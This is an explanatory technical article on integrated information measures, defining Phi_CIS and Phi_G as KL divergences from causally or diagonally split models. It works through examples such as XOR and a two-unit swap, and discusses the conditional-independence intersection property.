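# Integrated information as a divergence from a causally split model: Phi_CIS, Phi_G and their conditional-independence constraints

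## What is integrated information, and what does a reader need to know first?

Integrated information, usually written Φ (phi), is a measure of how much information a system generates as a whole, beyond what its parts generate on their own. It comes from integrated information theory (IIT), a theory of consciousness that Giulio Tononi of the University of Wisconsin put forward in 2004. The theory holds that consciousness is integrated information, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness* compares its standing to that of mass or charge in a particle. Researchers also compute versions of Φ for simulated networks, brain recordings and artificial agents to see how strongly the parts of a system influence one another, and these calculations do not depend on any view about consciousness.

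One way to calculate Φ is to measure how far a system's actual statistics are from the nearest statistics it could have if its parts did not influence one another. Oizumi, Tsuchiya and Amari (2015) proposed such a measure in *A unified framework for information integration based on information geometry* and called it $\Phi_G$. In *Complexity as Causal Information Integration*, Langer and Ay (2020) call the same measure $\Phi_{CIS}$, after the conditional independence statements (limits on which variables may depend on which) that define it, and use $\Phi_G$ for a different measure.

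Tononi (2004), in *An information integration theory of consciousness*, began with a photodiode, a light sensor with two states, on and off. Entering either state yields 1 bit of information. A camera chip with a million such sensors has $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible states and so yields a million bits. Yet if someone cut the chip into single photodiodes, the camera would perform exactly as before, because no photodiode affects any other. The chip therefore integrates none of its information. In a brain, by contrast, cutting the connections between elements has drastic effects. In a 2008 sentence that Langer and Ay quote, Tononi described integrated information as what causal interactions in the whole generate "over and above the information generated by the parts".

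### From 2004 to version 4.0

Tononi's 2004 measure divides a set of neuron-like elements into two groups, A and B. It replaces the outputs of A with random noise, so that every pattern A could send is equally likely, and measures how varied the responses of B are. It then does the same from B to A and adds the two results. Φ is the value of this sum for the division of the system where the sum is lowest relative to what the two groups could carry. Φ describes a capacity because it covers every effect that A could have on B, including effects that never occur while the system runs undisturbed.

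Balduzzi and Tononi (2008), in *Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems*, attached Φ to a particular state instead. They treat all past states as equally likely beforehand and work out which of them could have led to the present one. In one example, each of three AND gates takes input from the other two and fires only if both fired a moment earlier. Only one of the eight possible past states (110) could have produced state 001, so the system generates 3 bits when it is in that state. The silent state 000 has four possible causes, so it generates only 1 bit. Φ is the difference between the information the whole system gives about its past and the information its parts give separately.

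*From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* (Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi, 2014) introduced version 3.0 and labelled the earlier versions 1.0 and 2.0. Version 3.0 starts from axioms about experience, such as that each experience is unified, and turns them into requirements on physical systems. It considers possible effects as well as possible causes, and it compares probability distributions by the "earth mover's distance", the work needed to turn one distribution into another by moving probability. In version 4.0, presented in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023) replaced that distance with their own measure, the intrinsic difference, and added an explicit account of how the causal roles of different groups of elements overlap. Although the calculation has changed a great deal, Langer, van Oostrum and Ay (2024) point out in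 *Integrated Information in the Active Inference Framework* that the versions share the plan of measuring how far a system differs from one that cannot integrate information. The Cirelli-Tononi Lab's publication list includes several papers on the theory from 2025.

### A single state, or an average over states

Since 2008, the theory's own measures have applied to a system in one particular state. They are based on interventions, in which the theorist puts the system into each of its possible states and notes what follows. Albantakis and colleagues defend both choices by appealing to what they call the intrinsic perspective. They argue that what a system is for itself should not depend on an outside observer's average over many states, or on how often that observer saw each state.

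This works for a small logic circuit, but *Measuring Integrated Information from the Decoding Perspective* describes two obstacles to applying it to a brain. First, the calculation needs a complete table of transition probabilities, which gives the chance of each next state given each present state, and some states may never occur during a reasonable period of observation. Second, it needs a distribution of maximum entropy, or complete ignorance, over past states. For a finite list of states this is the uniform distribution, but for a continuous quantity such as a voltage it is not uniquely defined.

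In *Practical Measures of Integrated Information for Time-Series Data*, Barrett and Seth (2011) used the distribution of past states that the system actually shows and averaged over present states, which gives a single number for a stretch of data. They acknowledged that their measure describes a process, what the system does, whereas the older one described a capacity. Mediano, Seth and Barrett (2018), in *Measuring Integrated Information*, call the interventional measures "causal" and the others "dynamical" or "empirical", and warn against treating the empirical ones as approximations of the theory's own Φ. They add that a long recording is unlikely to keep the same statistics throughout, and that in a short one the system may not have visited all the states it would eventually reach.

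$\Phi_{CIS}$ belongs to the empirical, distribution-based family of measures. Its literature still uses the word "causal" freely, so Oizumi, Tsuchiya and Amari caution that they mean causality inferred statistically from limited observation, which need not be physical causation.

The families are not sharply divided, because they differ in several separate choices and a measure can take some from each. *Computing Integrated Information* (Krohn and Ostwald, 2016) reformulates version 3.0 without interventions, deriving everything from one joint distribution over two adjacent moments. But it keeps a uniform distribution over the earlier moment and a separate value for each state.

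### The probability involved

A system of $n$ units has a past state $X = (X_1, \dots, X_n)$ and, one time step later, a present state $Y = (Y_1, \dots, Y_n)$. Lowercase letters denote particular values. Langer and Ay assume that the present depends only on the state immediately before it (a Markov process) and that the statistics do not change over time (stationarity), so they need to consider only one step, from $X$ to $Y$.

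A single unit will do for most of the definitions. Suppose it takes the values 0 and 1 equally often, and that from one moment to the next it keeps its value three times out of four. The **joint distribution** $p(x,y)$ lists the probability of each combination of past and present:

| | $y=0$ | $y=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x=0$ | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| $x=1$ | 1/8 | 3/8 |

The **conditional distribution** $p(y|x) = p(x,y)/p(x)$ is the probability of a present value given the past value. Here $p(y{=}1|x{=}1) = (3/8)/(1/2) = 3/4$. Since $p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y|x)$, the joint distribution contains both how often each past state occurs and what tends to follow it. *Geometry of Information Integration* (Amari, Tsuchiya and Oizumi, 2017) therefore uses the joint distribution as the full description of what passes through a system in one step.

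**Entropy** measures uncertainty: $H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$, in bits. Tononi's examples are a fair coin, with 1 bit, and a fair die, with $\log_2 6 \approx 2.59$ bits. The unit above is a fair coin at each moment taken alone, so $H(X) = H(Y) = 1$. **Conditional entropy** is the uncertainty left over about one variable, on average, after learning another:

$$H(Y|X) = -\sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\log_2 p(y|x).$$

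For the unit, it is 0.81 bits. Knowing the past reduces the uncertainty only a little, because the unit changes its value a quarter of the time.

The reduction from 1 bit to 0.81 is the **mutual information**, $I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y|X) = 0.19$ bits. It is symmetric, so the present is as informative about the past as the past is about the present. It also illustrates the difference between the two families of measures. If a unit copies its input without error, the mutual information between input and output is 1 bit when both inputs are equally likely, as an experimenter could arrange, but 0.47 bits when the input happens to be 0 nine times out of ten. The mechanism is the same in both cases, so the difference comes only from the input frequencies.

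Next comes the tool for comparing one distribution with another. The **Kullback-Leibler divergence** from $p$ to $q$ is

$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{q(x,y)}.$$

*Efficient Algorithms for Searching the Minimum Information Partition in Integrated Information Theory* (2017) interprets the divergence as the information lost when $q$ is used in place of $p$. Let $p$ be the table above, and let $q$ be the distribution of a unit whose past and present are unrelated, with 1/4 in every cell. The divergence from $p$ to $q$ is 0.19 bits. This equals the mutual information, because mutual information is the divergence from the actual joint distribution to the product $p(x)p(y)$. The divergence from $q$ to $p$ is 0.21 bits, so the order matters, and the divergence is a "distance" only in a loose sense. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are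 identical.

With more than one unit, a third variable can get in the way. **Conditional mutual information** is the information two variables share once a third is known:

$$I(A;B|C) = H(A|C) - H(A|B,C).$$

Oizumi, Tsuchiya and Amari give an example in which conditional mutual information behaves very differently from ordinary mutual information. Two units start in any of their four joint states with equal probability, and at the next moment both take the value 1 if their past values differed and 0 if they matched (the XOR rule). Knowing $X_2$ alone does not help predict $Y_1$, so $I(Y_1;X_2) = 0$. But once $X_1$ is known, adding $X_2$ makes it possible to predict $Y_1$ with certainty, so $I(Y_1;X_2|X_1) = 1$ bit.

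Two variables $A$ and $B$ are **conditionally independent** given a third, $C$, when their conditional mutual information is zero. This is written $A \perp B \mid C$. Equivalently, $p(a|b,c) = p(a|c)$, so once $c$ is known, learning $b$ doesn't change the probability of $a$. Conditioning can remove a dependence, just as it created one under XOR. Suppose two unconnected units each keep their own past value three times out of four, and their past values agree three times out of four because of some earlier cause. Then $Y_1$ agrees with $X_2$ five times out of eight, and the two share about 0.05 bits. But when $X_1 = 1$, the chance that $Y_1 = 1$ is 3/4 whether $X_2$ is 0 or 1, and when $X_1 = 0$, it is 1/4 in both cases, so $Y_1 \perp X_2 \mid X_1$.

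### Parts, and a system without links between them

A **partition** divides a system's units into two or more non-empty groups, with each unit in exactly one group. A system of three units has four partitions: three that separate one unit from the other two, and one that separates all three.

The measured integration depends on how the system is divided. In a four-unit example from Balduzzi and Tononi, the units form two separate couples, and the members of each couple copy each other's last output. The whole system generates 4 bits of information. If the division separates one couple from the other, each couple generates 2 bits on its own, which accounts for all 4 bits, so Φ is 0. If the division instead separates the partners in each couple, the parts account for none of the 4 bits, which makes the system look highly integrated when it is not. The theory therefore uses the minimum information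 partition, the division across which the parts are least integrated.

Even with the right division, we cannot read how much the parts influence each other directly off the joint distribution. Total mutual information does not measure this influence, because it is 4 bits for the two couples whether or not anything passes between them.

Barrett and Seth took the information the whole carries about its past and subtracted the sum of what each part carries about its own past. The result can be negative when the parts resemble each other. Suppose two units are either both 0 or both 1, with equal probability, and each copies its own past value. The whole carries 1 bit about its past and so does each part, so the result is $1 - 2 = -1$ bit. Mediano and colleagues note that a negative value makes some sense as a sign of redundancy, where several parts carry the same information, but is a poor measure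 of integration. Adding up the contributions of individual links can instead give too large a value. In the XOR system, $X_2$ contributes 1 bit to $Y_1$ and $X_1$ contributes 1 bit to $Y_2$, for a total of 2 bits, but the whole past carries only 1 bit about the whole present.

Both failures come from building the number from pieces. We can instead describe a complete system in which the influence is absent, with its own joint distribution $q(x,y)$, and measure how far the actual $p(x,y)$ diverges from $q(x,y)$. Amari and colleagues call this system a split version of the original. The two copying units don't depend on each other, so their split version is the system itself and the divergence is correctly 0. For XOR, the split version removes all the links between the units at once, so the same bit isn't counted twice.

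Defining the split version is harder, because there are many ways to remove an influence from a probability distribution. Tegmark (2016), in *Improved Measures of Integrated Information*, sorted the possible measures by how they factorize the system, which distributions they compare and how they compare them. He counted hundreds of combinations, but only a handful met his minimum requirements for attractive properties.

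## How does projecting onto a split model produce a value of Phi?

One family of measures settles in advance how to compare the actual system with its split version, and leaves open only which distributions count as split. Each measure in the family starts from a **split model**, a set $\mathcal{M}$ of joint distributions $q(x,y)$ that lack certain dependencies between the parts. Φ is then the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the actual distribution $p$ to any member of the set:

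$$\Phi_{\mathcal{M}} = \min_{q \in \mathcal{M}} D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q).$$

The member of $\mathcal{M}$ that achieves the minimum, written $q^*$, is the **projection** of $p$ onto $\mathcal{M}$. Langer and Ay write an infimum instead of a minimum to cover the case where the divergence can get arbitrarily close to a lower bound that no member of $\mathcal{M}$ reaches.

The approach goes back to the mathematician Nihat Ay. Researchers usually measured the interdependence of several units by the divergence of their joint distribution at one moment from the distribution they would have if they were independent. In *Information geometry on complexity and stochastic interaction* (2001), Ay pointed out that this leaves out time, and extended the comparison to Markov chains so that it covers the step from one state to the next. The preprint is dated December 2001, but *Entropy* published it only in 2015.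 By then, as Amari and colleagues note, other researchers had proposed the same quantity as a measure of integrated information. In *Unified framework for information integration based on information geometry* (2016), Oizumi and colleagues showed that the same formula gives several familiar quantities when the split model changes.

### Finding the nearest distribution

The smallest case is a single binary unit at two successive moments, which has four possible outcomes. Their probabilities add up to 1, so three of them determine the fourth, and every distribution is a point in a solid tetrahedron. At each corner, one outcome is certain. The distributions $q$ in which past and present are independent satisfy $q(0,0)\,q(1,1) = q(0,1)\,q(1,0)$ and form a curved surface inside the tetrahedron.

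The distribution $p$ of the unit that keeps its value three times out of four lies off this sheet. The points $q$ for which $D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ is at most $c$ form a rounded region around $p$, which expands as $c$ grows from zero until it touches the sheet. The point of contact is the projection, here the centre of the tetrahedron, where every outcome has probability 1/4. The value of $c$ at contact is Φ, here 0.19 bits. The construction is the same for two binary units, but it can't be drawn because their 16 joint outcomes require 15 dimensions.

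The divergence is the average of $\log_2 [p(x,y)/q(x,y)]$ over the steps that the actual system takes, so the projection is the member of $\mathcal{M}$ that makes the system's behaviour least surprising. If Φ is 1 bit, a typical step is twice as probable under $p$ as under the best split distribution. If $q$ gives zero probability to any step that the system sometimes takes, the divergence is infinite, however well $q$ fits the other steps.

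### Larger split models give smaller values

Suppose one split model lies inside another, $\mathcal{M}_2 \subset \mathcal{M}_1$. Every candidate in $\mathcal{M}_2$ is then also a candidate in $\mathcal{M}_1$, so a search through $\mathcal{M}_1$ finds something at least as close to $p$. Amari and colleagues state the resulting rule:

$$\mathcal{M}_2 \subset \mathcal{M}_1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \Phi_{\mathcal{M}_1} \le \Phi_{\mathcal{M}_2}.$$

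The two values are equal when the projection onto $\mathcal{M}_1$ lies in $\mathcal{M}_2$. A "split" model containing every distribution would contain $p$ itself and give Φ = 0 for every system. A small Φ can thus come from weak influence between the parts or from a permissive split model, so values computed with different split models are not interchangeable.

Oizumi and colleagues use the rule to order split models. A system of two units has four links across time, one from each past value to each present value. Removing one more link adds a constraint, which shrinks the model, so the divergence rises or stays the same. Two models that each lack a different single link have no fixed order, because neither contains the other.

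### Mutual information as the simplest case

The most drastic option is to remove all dependence of the present on the past. The split model is then the set $\mathcal{M}_I$ of all distributions of the form $q(x)\,q(y)$. To find the projection, multiply and divide by $p(x)\,p(y)$ inside the logarithm:

$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)} + D_{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,q(x)\big) + D_{KL}\big(p(y)\,\|\,q(y)\big).$$

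The sum is the mutual information $I(X;Y)$, which does not depend on $q$. The two divergences are never negative, and both are zero when $q(x) = p(x)$ and $q(y) = p(y)$. The projection is therefore $p(x)\,p(y)$, and Φ for this split model is $I(X;Y)$.

The formula also shows why Oizumi and colleagues call the projection "orthogonal". Its last two divergences add up to the divergence from the projection $p(x)\,p(y)$ to $q(x)\,q(y)$, so the divergence from $p$ to any member of $\mathcal{M}_I$ equals the divergence from $p$ to the projection plus the divergence from the projection to that member. This is Pythagoras's theorem with divergences in place of squared lengths and the right angle at the projection. It holds because $\mathcal{M}_I$, although it looks curved in the tetrahedron, is flat in coordinates that use logarithms of probabilities.

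### The causally split model

Mutual information includes each part's influence on itself, so Oizumi and colleagues removed only the links that run from one part to another. For single units, their **causally split model** is

$$\mathcal{M}_{CIS} = \{\, q : q(y_i|x) = q(y_i|x_i) \text{ for every } i \,\}.$$

Given a unit's own past, the pasts of the other units make no difference to the probabilities of its present. This is a statistical stand-in for the absence of influence between units, and the measure that goes with it is

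$$\Phi_{CIS} = \min_{q\in\mathcal{M}_{CIS}} D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q).$$

The same definition works for larger parts. If a partition divides the system into parts $P_1, \dots, P_m$, and $x_{P_k}$ and $y_{P_k}$ are the past and present states of part $P_k$, the constraints become

$$q(y_{P_k}|x) = q(y_{P_k}|x_{P_k}) \text{ for every } k.$$

With three units and the partition $\{1,2\},\{3\}$, for instance, $y_1$ may depend on $x_2$ but not on $x_3$.

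The constraints set no condition on how the present states of different parts depend on one another. Mediano and colleagues stress that the parts may remain correlated even though the split cuts the connections between them. *Information integration in large brain networks*, which applies the measure to networks of brain regions, describes the disconnected parts as evolving independently, but the constraints do not require this. In $\mathcal{M}_{CIS}$, two parts can still change together at each step, as long as neither part's present, taken alone, depends on the other's past.

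Counting free parameters shows how much room this leaves. The joint distribution of two binary units has 15. The constraints say that $q(y_1{=}1|x_1,x_2)$ must not change with $x_2$, either when $x_1 = 0$ or when $x_1 = 1$, and they say the same about $y_2$ and $x_1$. That makes four equations, which leave 11 parameters. In $\mathcal{M}_I$ only six remain, three for $q(x)$ and three for $q(y)$. (Amari and colleagues count 8 dimensions out of 10 for the causally split model, because they ignore interactions among three or more variables.)

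Merging units into larger parts can increase $\Phi_{CIS}$, so a coarser partition does not always give a smaller value. Take three units whose past values are independent fair coins. At each step, unit 1 takes the value of an outside coin flip $W$, unit 2 takes the value $W$ XOR $x_3$, and unit 3 takes the value of a fresh coin. Each present value, taken alone, is a fair coin whatever the past was, so the system satisfies all the single-unit constraints and $\Phi_{CIS} = 0$. Now treat units 1 and 2 as one part. Their values differ exactly when $x_3 = 1$, so the present state of this part depends on the past of unit 3. For a given past, $(y_1,y_2)$ can take only two of its four values in the actual system, but the nearest split distribution has to spread its probability over all four, and $\Phi_{CIS}$ is 1 bit. The rule for nested models does not apply here because neither split model contains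 the other.

### The best split distribution keeps the actual past

The search for the projection onto $\mathcal{M}_{CIS}$ becomes simpler after one step of algebra. Since $p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y|x)$, and likewise for $q$, the logarithm separates into a part for $X$ and a part for $Y$ given $X$:

$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = D_{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,q(x)\big) + \sum_x p(x)\, D_{KL}\big(p(y|x)\,\|\,q(y|x)\big).$$

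The constraints concern only the conditional distributions $q(y|x)$. They require $q(y_i|x)$ to be the same for all past states that share the same $x_i$, and this stays true however often each past state occurs. So take any $q$ in $\mathcal{M}_{CIS}$, replace its $q(x)$ by $p(x)$, and leave $q(y|x)$ alone. The result still belongs to $\mathcal{M}_{CIS}$. The term for $X$ falls to zero and the term for $Y$ given $X$ does not change, so the divergence can only go down. The best $q$ therefore has $q(x) = p(x)$, and

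$$\Phi_{CIS} = \min_{q(y|x)} \sum_x p(x)\, D_{KL}\big(p(y|x)\,\|\,q(y|x)\big),$$

where the minimum runs over the conditional distributions that satisfy the constraints. Langer and Ay argue that a split system should leave the distribution of the past untouched, because the measure concerns the step from $X$ to $Y$. For $\mathcal{M}_{CIS}$ no extra condition is necessary. In particular, any correlation between the units' past states carries over to the split version at no cost.

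### Upper and lower limits

The bounds that Oizumi and colleagues require of any measure of integrated information are

$$0 \le \Phi_{CIS} \le I(X;Y).$$

$\Phi_{CIS}$ is never negative because it is a divergence, and it is zero exactly when $p$ satisfies the constraints of $\mathcal{M}_{CIS}$. For any $q$ in $\mathcal{M}_I$, the present is independent of the past, so $q(y_i|x) = q(y_i) = q(y_i|x_i)$ for every $i$, and $q$ satisfies the same constraints. Hence $\mathcal{M}_I \subset \mathcal{M}_{CIS}$, and the rule for nested models gives the upper bound $\Phi_{CIS} \le I(X;Y)$. The same proof works for larger parts.

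Oizumi and colleagues justify the upper bound by arguing that splitting a system cannot destroy more information than passes through it. Langer and Ay give another reason for wanting the split model to contain $\mathcal{M}_I$. Suppose an outside influence correlates the present states of a system's parts, but the present is independent of the past. No information passes from one moment to the next, so integrated information should be zero. It is zero for every such system only if the split model contains all of $\mathcal{M}_I$.

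The nesting rule gives a sharper lower bound as well. Oizumi and colleagues consider the split model that lacks a single link, from $x_i$ to $y_j$. Its members satisfy $q(y_j|x) = q(y_j|\tilde{x}_i)$, where $\tilde{x}_i$ stands for the past states of all units except unit $i$. The divergence from this model is

$$H(Y_j|\tilde{X}_i) - H(Y_j|X),$$

which is the conditional mutual information of $x_i$ and $y_j$ given the rest of the past. Its usual name in this setting is the **conditional transfer entropy** from $x_i$ to $y_j$. Every member of $\mathcal{M}_{CIS}$ satisfies this constraint whenever $i \ne j$, since its $y_j$ depends on no past state but $x_j$. So $\Phi_{CIS}$ is at least as large as the largest single transfer entropy between different units.

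These limits determine $\Phi_{CIS}$ for the XOR system, in which both units take the value 1 if their past values differed. The mutual information and each transfer entropy between the units equal 1 bit, so $\Phi_{CIS}$ must also be 1 bit.

### A worked example: the swap

Suppose two units exchange their values, so that the present values are $y_1 = x_2$ and $y_2 = x_1$, where the past values $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent fair coin flips. All four present states are equally likely and the past determines the present completely, so $I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y|X) = 2 - 0 = 2$ bits. The transfer entropy from each unit to the other is 1 bit. The limits therefore place $\Phi_{CIS}$ between 1 and 2 bits without determining its exact value.

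The best $q$ has $q(x) = 1/4$ for each past state. Since the actual system gives probability 1 to one present state $y(x)$ for each past state $x$, the divergence reduces to

$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x \tfrac14 \log_2 \frac{1}{q(y(x)|x)}.$$

So the task is to give the four transitions that really occur as much probability as the constraints allow.

In one candidate, each unit keeps its own value. The units don't influence each other, but this model gives zero probability to the transition from 01 to 10, which the swap makes every time it starts from 01, so the divergence is infinite. Another candidate treats $y_1$ and $y_2$ as two independent fair coins. It gives each transition the swap makes a probability of 1/4, so the divergence is 2 bits.

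A better choice uses the freedom that $\mathcal{M}_{CIS}$ leaves to the present states. In the swap, the present values differ exactly when the past values differed, so $y_1$ XOR $y_2$ equals $x_1$ XOR $x_2$. Let $q$ preserve this relation and choose with probability 1/2 between the two present states that satisfy it:

| Past $x_1x_2$ | Present $y_1y_2$ in the swap | Present $y_1y_2$ under $q$, probability 1/2 each |
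|---|---|---|
| 00 | 00 | 00 or 11 |
| 01 | 10 | 01 or 10 |
| 10 | 01 | 01 or 10 |
| 11 | 11 | 00 or 11 |

In every row, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are each 0 half the time and 1 half the time. Neither depends on the past, so $q$ belongs to $\mathcal{M}_{CIS}$. Each actual transition has probability 1/2 under $q$, so the divergence is $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit.

No other member of $\mathcal{M}_{CIS}$ does better. A pair of values cannot be more probable than one of its members, so

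$$q(y|x) \le q(y_1|x) = q(y_1|x_1).$$

Consider the two past states with $x_1 = 0$, and let $a = q(y_1{=}1|x_1{=}0)$. From 00 the swap produces $y_1 = 0$, so the actual transition has probability at most $1-a$. From 01 it produces $y_1 = 1$, so the actual transition has probability at most $a$. The average of $\log_2 (1/q)$ over these two past states is therefore at least

$$\tfrac12 \log_2\frac{1}{1-a} + \tfrac12\log_2\frac1a = \tfrac12\log_2\frac{1}{a(1-a)} \ge \tfrac12 \log_2 4 = 1,$$

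because $a(1-a)$ is never greater than 1/4. The same argument applies when $x_1 = 1$. So the divergence is at least 1 bit for every member of $\mathcal{M}_{CIS}$, and $\Phi_{CIS}$ of the swap is exactly 1 bit.

The value is 1 bit rather than 2, even though each unit's present value depends only on the other unit's past value, because the optimal $q$ can partly reproduce the swap without any connection between the units. In $q$, an outside coin affects both units. On heads, both keep their own values, and on tails, both change them. The swap also keeps both values when they match and changes both when they differ. The coin therefore reproduces the swap's behaviour except for which of the two happens on a given occasion, and this accounts for the 1 bit. If a researcher knew that no such coin existed, allowing for one would hide half of the exchange.

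The swap example also shows that, for discrete variables, removing the links one by one does not lead all the way to $\mathcal{M}_I$, which requires the present state as a whole to be independent of the past. The ordering of split models by their links can suggest otherwise, because Oizumi and colleagues place mutual information at the top, as the divergence when all four links are gone. Under the optimal $q$ for the swap, neither $y_1$ nor $y_2$ depends on either past value, so all four links are absent when we look at one present unit at a time. Yet past and present still share 1 bit, namely whether the two values differ.

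### One symbol, two measures

Langer and Ay use the symbol $\Phi_G$ for another measure, the divergence from a different set, the diagonally split model. They take this usage from Amari's 2016 textbook on information geometry. Amari also helped to introduce the first $\Phi_G$, so he has used the symbol for both measures.

| | Causally split model | Diagonally split model |
|---|---|---|
| Oizumi and colleagues | $\Phi_G$ | no symbol |
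| Amari and colleagues | $\Phi_G$ | $\Phi_{DS}$ |
| Mediano and colleagues | $\Phi_G$ | no symbol |
| Langer and Ay | $\Phi_{CIS}$ | $\Phi_G$ |

The choice of split model can change the value of $\Phi$. For the swap, the nearest member of the diagonally split model gives all 16 combinations of past and present the same probability, so the divergence is 2 bits. The $\Phi_G$ of the swap is thus 1 bit in Oizumi and colleagues' notation and 2 bits in Langer and Ay's. The names $\Phi_{CIS}$ and $\Phi_{DS}$ avoid this ambiguity. A paper's $\Phi_G$ is $\Phi_{CIS}$ if its split model is defined by the condition $q(y_i|x) = q(y_i|x_i)$, and $\Phi_{DS}$ if the model is defined by a product of the form $f(x)\,g(y)\prod_i h_i(x_i,y_i)$.

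## Why does a conditional-independence constraint stand for "no cross-influence"?

The causally split model's defining condition, $q(y_i|x) = q(y_i|x_i)$, constrains probabilities, whereas "no part influences another" describes how a system works. Oizumi and colleagues connected the two by starting with a single arrow from the past state of one unit to the present state of another.

### Removing one arrow

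Removing the arrow from $x_i$ to $y_j$ means requiring $Y_j \perp X_i \mid \tilde{X}_i$, where $\tilde{X}_i$ is the past states of all units except unit $i$. Without the conditioning, unconnected units with correlated pasts would seem to influence each other, and the influence in the XOR system would go undetected.

How much does removing the arrow cost? Write the actual distribution as a product of three factors, with $\tilde{y}_j$ for the present states of all units except $j$:

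$$p(x,y) = p(x)\;p(y_j|x)\;p(\tilde{y}_j|x,y_j).$$

Every $q$ factorizes in the same way, so the divergence is a sum of three terms, one for each factor, and none of them is negative. The constraint affects only the middle factor. The projection can therefore copy the outer two from $p$, which makes their terms zero. For the middle factor the best choice is $p(y_j|\tilde{x}_i)$, the forecast of $y_j$ by someone who knows the whole past except $x_i$. What remains is

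$$\sum_{x,y_j} p(x,y_j)\log_2\frac{p(y_j|x)}{p(y_j|\tilde{x}_i)} = H(Y_j|\tilde{X}_i) - H(Y_j|X),$$

which is the conditional transfer entropy that set a lower limit on $\Phi_{CIS}$. Suppose unit 1 copies unit 2's last value three times out of four, and the past values are independent fair coins. Knowing $x_2$ as well as $x_1$ reduces the uncertainty about $y_1$ from 1 bit to 0.81, so the transfer entropy is 0.19 bits.

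Schreiber introduced transfer entropy in 2000 for a pair of time series and conditioned only on the past of the receiving series. The conditional version also conditions on the rest of the system. *Information Flows?* (2015) objects that transfer entropy does not measure a flow, because it attributes to one source influences that have no single location. For example, when the target is the XOR of $x_1$ and $x_2$, both inputs count as the source of the same bit.

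### From single arrows to the whole past

$\Phi_{CIS}$ removes every arrow between different units. In a system of two units, each present state has only one foreign past state to be independent of, so the single-arrow conditions are already the constraints of $\mathcal{M}_{CIS}$. With three units there is a gap. The single-arrow conditions for $y_1$ are

$$Y_1 \perp X_2 \mid (X_1,X_3) \quad\text{and}\quad Y_1 \perp X_3 \mid (X_1,X_2),$$

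while $\mathcal{M}_{CIS}$ requires $Y_1 \perp (X_2,X_3) \mid X_1$. The single-arrow conditions only rule out that $x_2$ helps someone who already knows $x_3$, and the reverse. The joint condition rules out that the two help someone who knows neither.

Langer and Ay prove that the joint condition follows from the single-arrow ones if the distribution is strictly positive, meaning that every combination of values has a probability above zero. For three units, each single-arrow condition gives an expression for the same quantity:

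$$q(y_1,x) = \frac{q(y_1,x_1,x_3)\,q(x)}{q(x_1,x_3)} = \frac{q(y_1,x_1,x_2)\,q(x)}{q(x_1,x_2)}.$$

Cancel $q(x)$ and multiply out the denominators:

$$q(y_1,x_1,x_3)\,q(x_1,x_2) = q(y_1,x_1,x_2)\,q(x_1,x_3).$$

Now sum both sides over $x_3$, which appears in one factor on each side:

$$q(y_1,x_1)\,q(x_1,x_2) = q(y_1,x_1,x_2)\,q(x_1).$$

Dividing by $q(x_1)\,q(x_1,x_2)$ gives $q(y_1|x_1,x_2) = q(y_1|x_1)$. The condition on $x_3$ already gives $q(y_1|x) = q(y_1|x_1,x_2)$, so $q(y_1|x) = q(y_1|x_1)$. In larger systems, the same argument removes one foreign past state at a time.

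The proof cancels $q(x)$, which requires every combination of past states to have positive probability. If some combination never occurs, both expressions for $q(y_1,x)$ are zero there whatever the other factors are, so the equation after the cancellation may be false for that combination, and the sum over $x_3$ could then include an incorrect term. Future states can have zero probability in this step, so deterministic systems such as XOR and the swap cause no trouble as long as all their past states occur.

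### When two past states always agree

Let $x_1$ be a fair coin, let $x_2 = x_3$ be a second, independent fair coin, and let $y_1$ copy $x_2$. Once $x_3$ is known, learning $x_2$ adds no information, and vice versa, so both single-arrow conditions hold. But $y_1$ still depends on the pair $(x_2,x_3)$ given $x_1$. The cancelled equation fails at the past state $(0,0,1)$, which never occurs. For $y_1 = 1$, its left side is $\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac14 = \tfrac1{16}$ and its right side is 0.

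The system can be completed by letting units 2 and 3 both take the value of one fresh coin flip at each step. Every transfer entropy between different units is then zero, but $\Phi_{CIS}$ is 1 bit, because $y_1$ shares 1 bit with $(x_2,x_3)$ given $x_1$, and the whole past shares no more than 1 bit with the whole present. A split model that imposed only the single-arrow conditions, and allowed past states with probability zero, would contain this system and give Φ = 0. Langer and Ay avoid this discrepancy by considering only strictly positive distributions, and Oizumi and colleagues avoid it by writing the joint condition into the definition.

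Statisticians call the step from the single statements to the joint one the Intersection property. Boege (2025), in *On the Intersection and Composition properties of conditional independence*, reviews when it holds and notes that strict positivity is sufficient but not necessary. When all three variables are binary, it can fail only if the two conditioning variables determine each other, as $x_2$ and $x_3$ do above. With more values, it can fail even when neither determines the other. Suppose $x_2$ and $x_3$ each take the values 0 to 3 and are always both low (0 or 1) or both high (2 or 3), but are otherwise unrelated. If $y_1$ depends only on whether they are low or high, either one is enough to predict it.

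Boege gives a weaker condition than positivity. Fix $x_1$, draw a dot for each value of $x_2$ and each value of $x_3$, and draw a line between two dots if the two values sometimes occur together. The single-arrow conditions force the probabilities of $y_1$ to be the same at both ends of every line, since

$$q(y_1|x_1,x_2) = q(y_1|x_1,x_2,x_3) = q(y_1|x_1,x_3)$$

whenever the combination occurs. If the lines connect all the dots, the probabilities are the same everywhere and the joint condition follows. Two binary units that always agree give two disconnected pieces. If $x_2 = 0$ ever occurs together with $x_3 = 1$, there is a single piece and the step is valid, even if the opposite disagreement never happens.

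*On the Intersection Property of Conditional Independence* (Peters, 2014) proves a similar result for continuous variables and gives an example of causal ambiguity. A variable $A$ lies between $-2$ and $-1$ or between 1 and 2. $B$ is $A$ plus noise too small to change its sign. A third variable is close to 10 when $B$ is positive and close to 0 when $B$ is negative. Because $A$ and $B$ always have the same sign, the joint distribution would be exactly the same if the third variable responded to $A$ directly. Peters knew of no method that could recover the correct causal arrows from observation alone. Likewise, observing the three-unit system cannot show whether unit 1 copies unit 2 or unit 3.

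### What the constraint leaves in place

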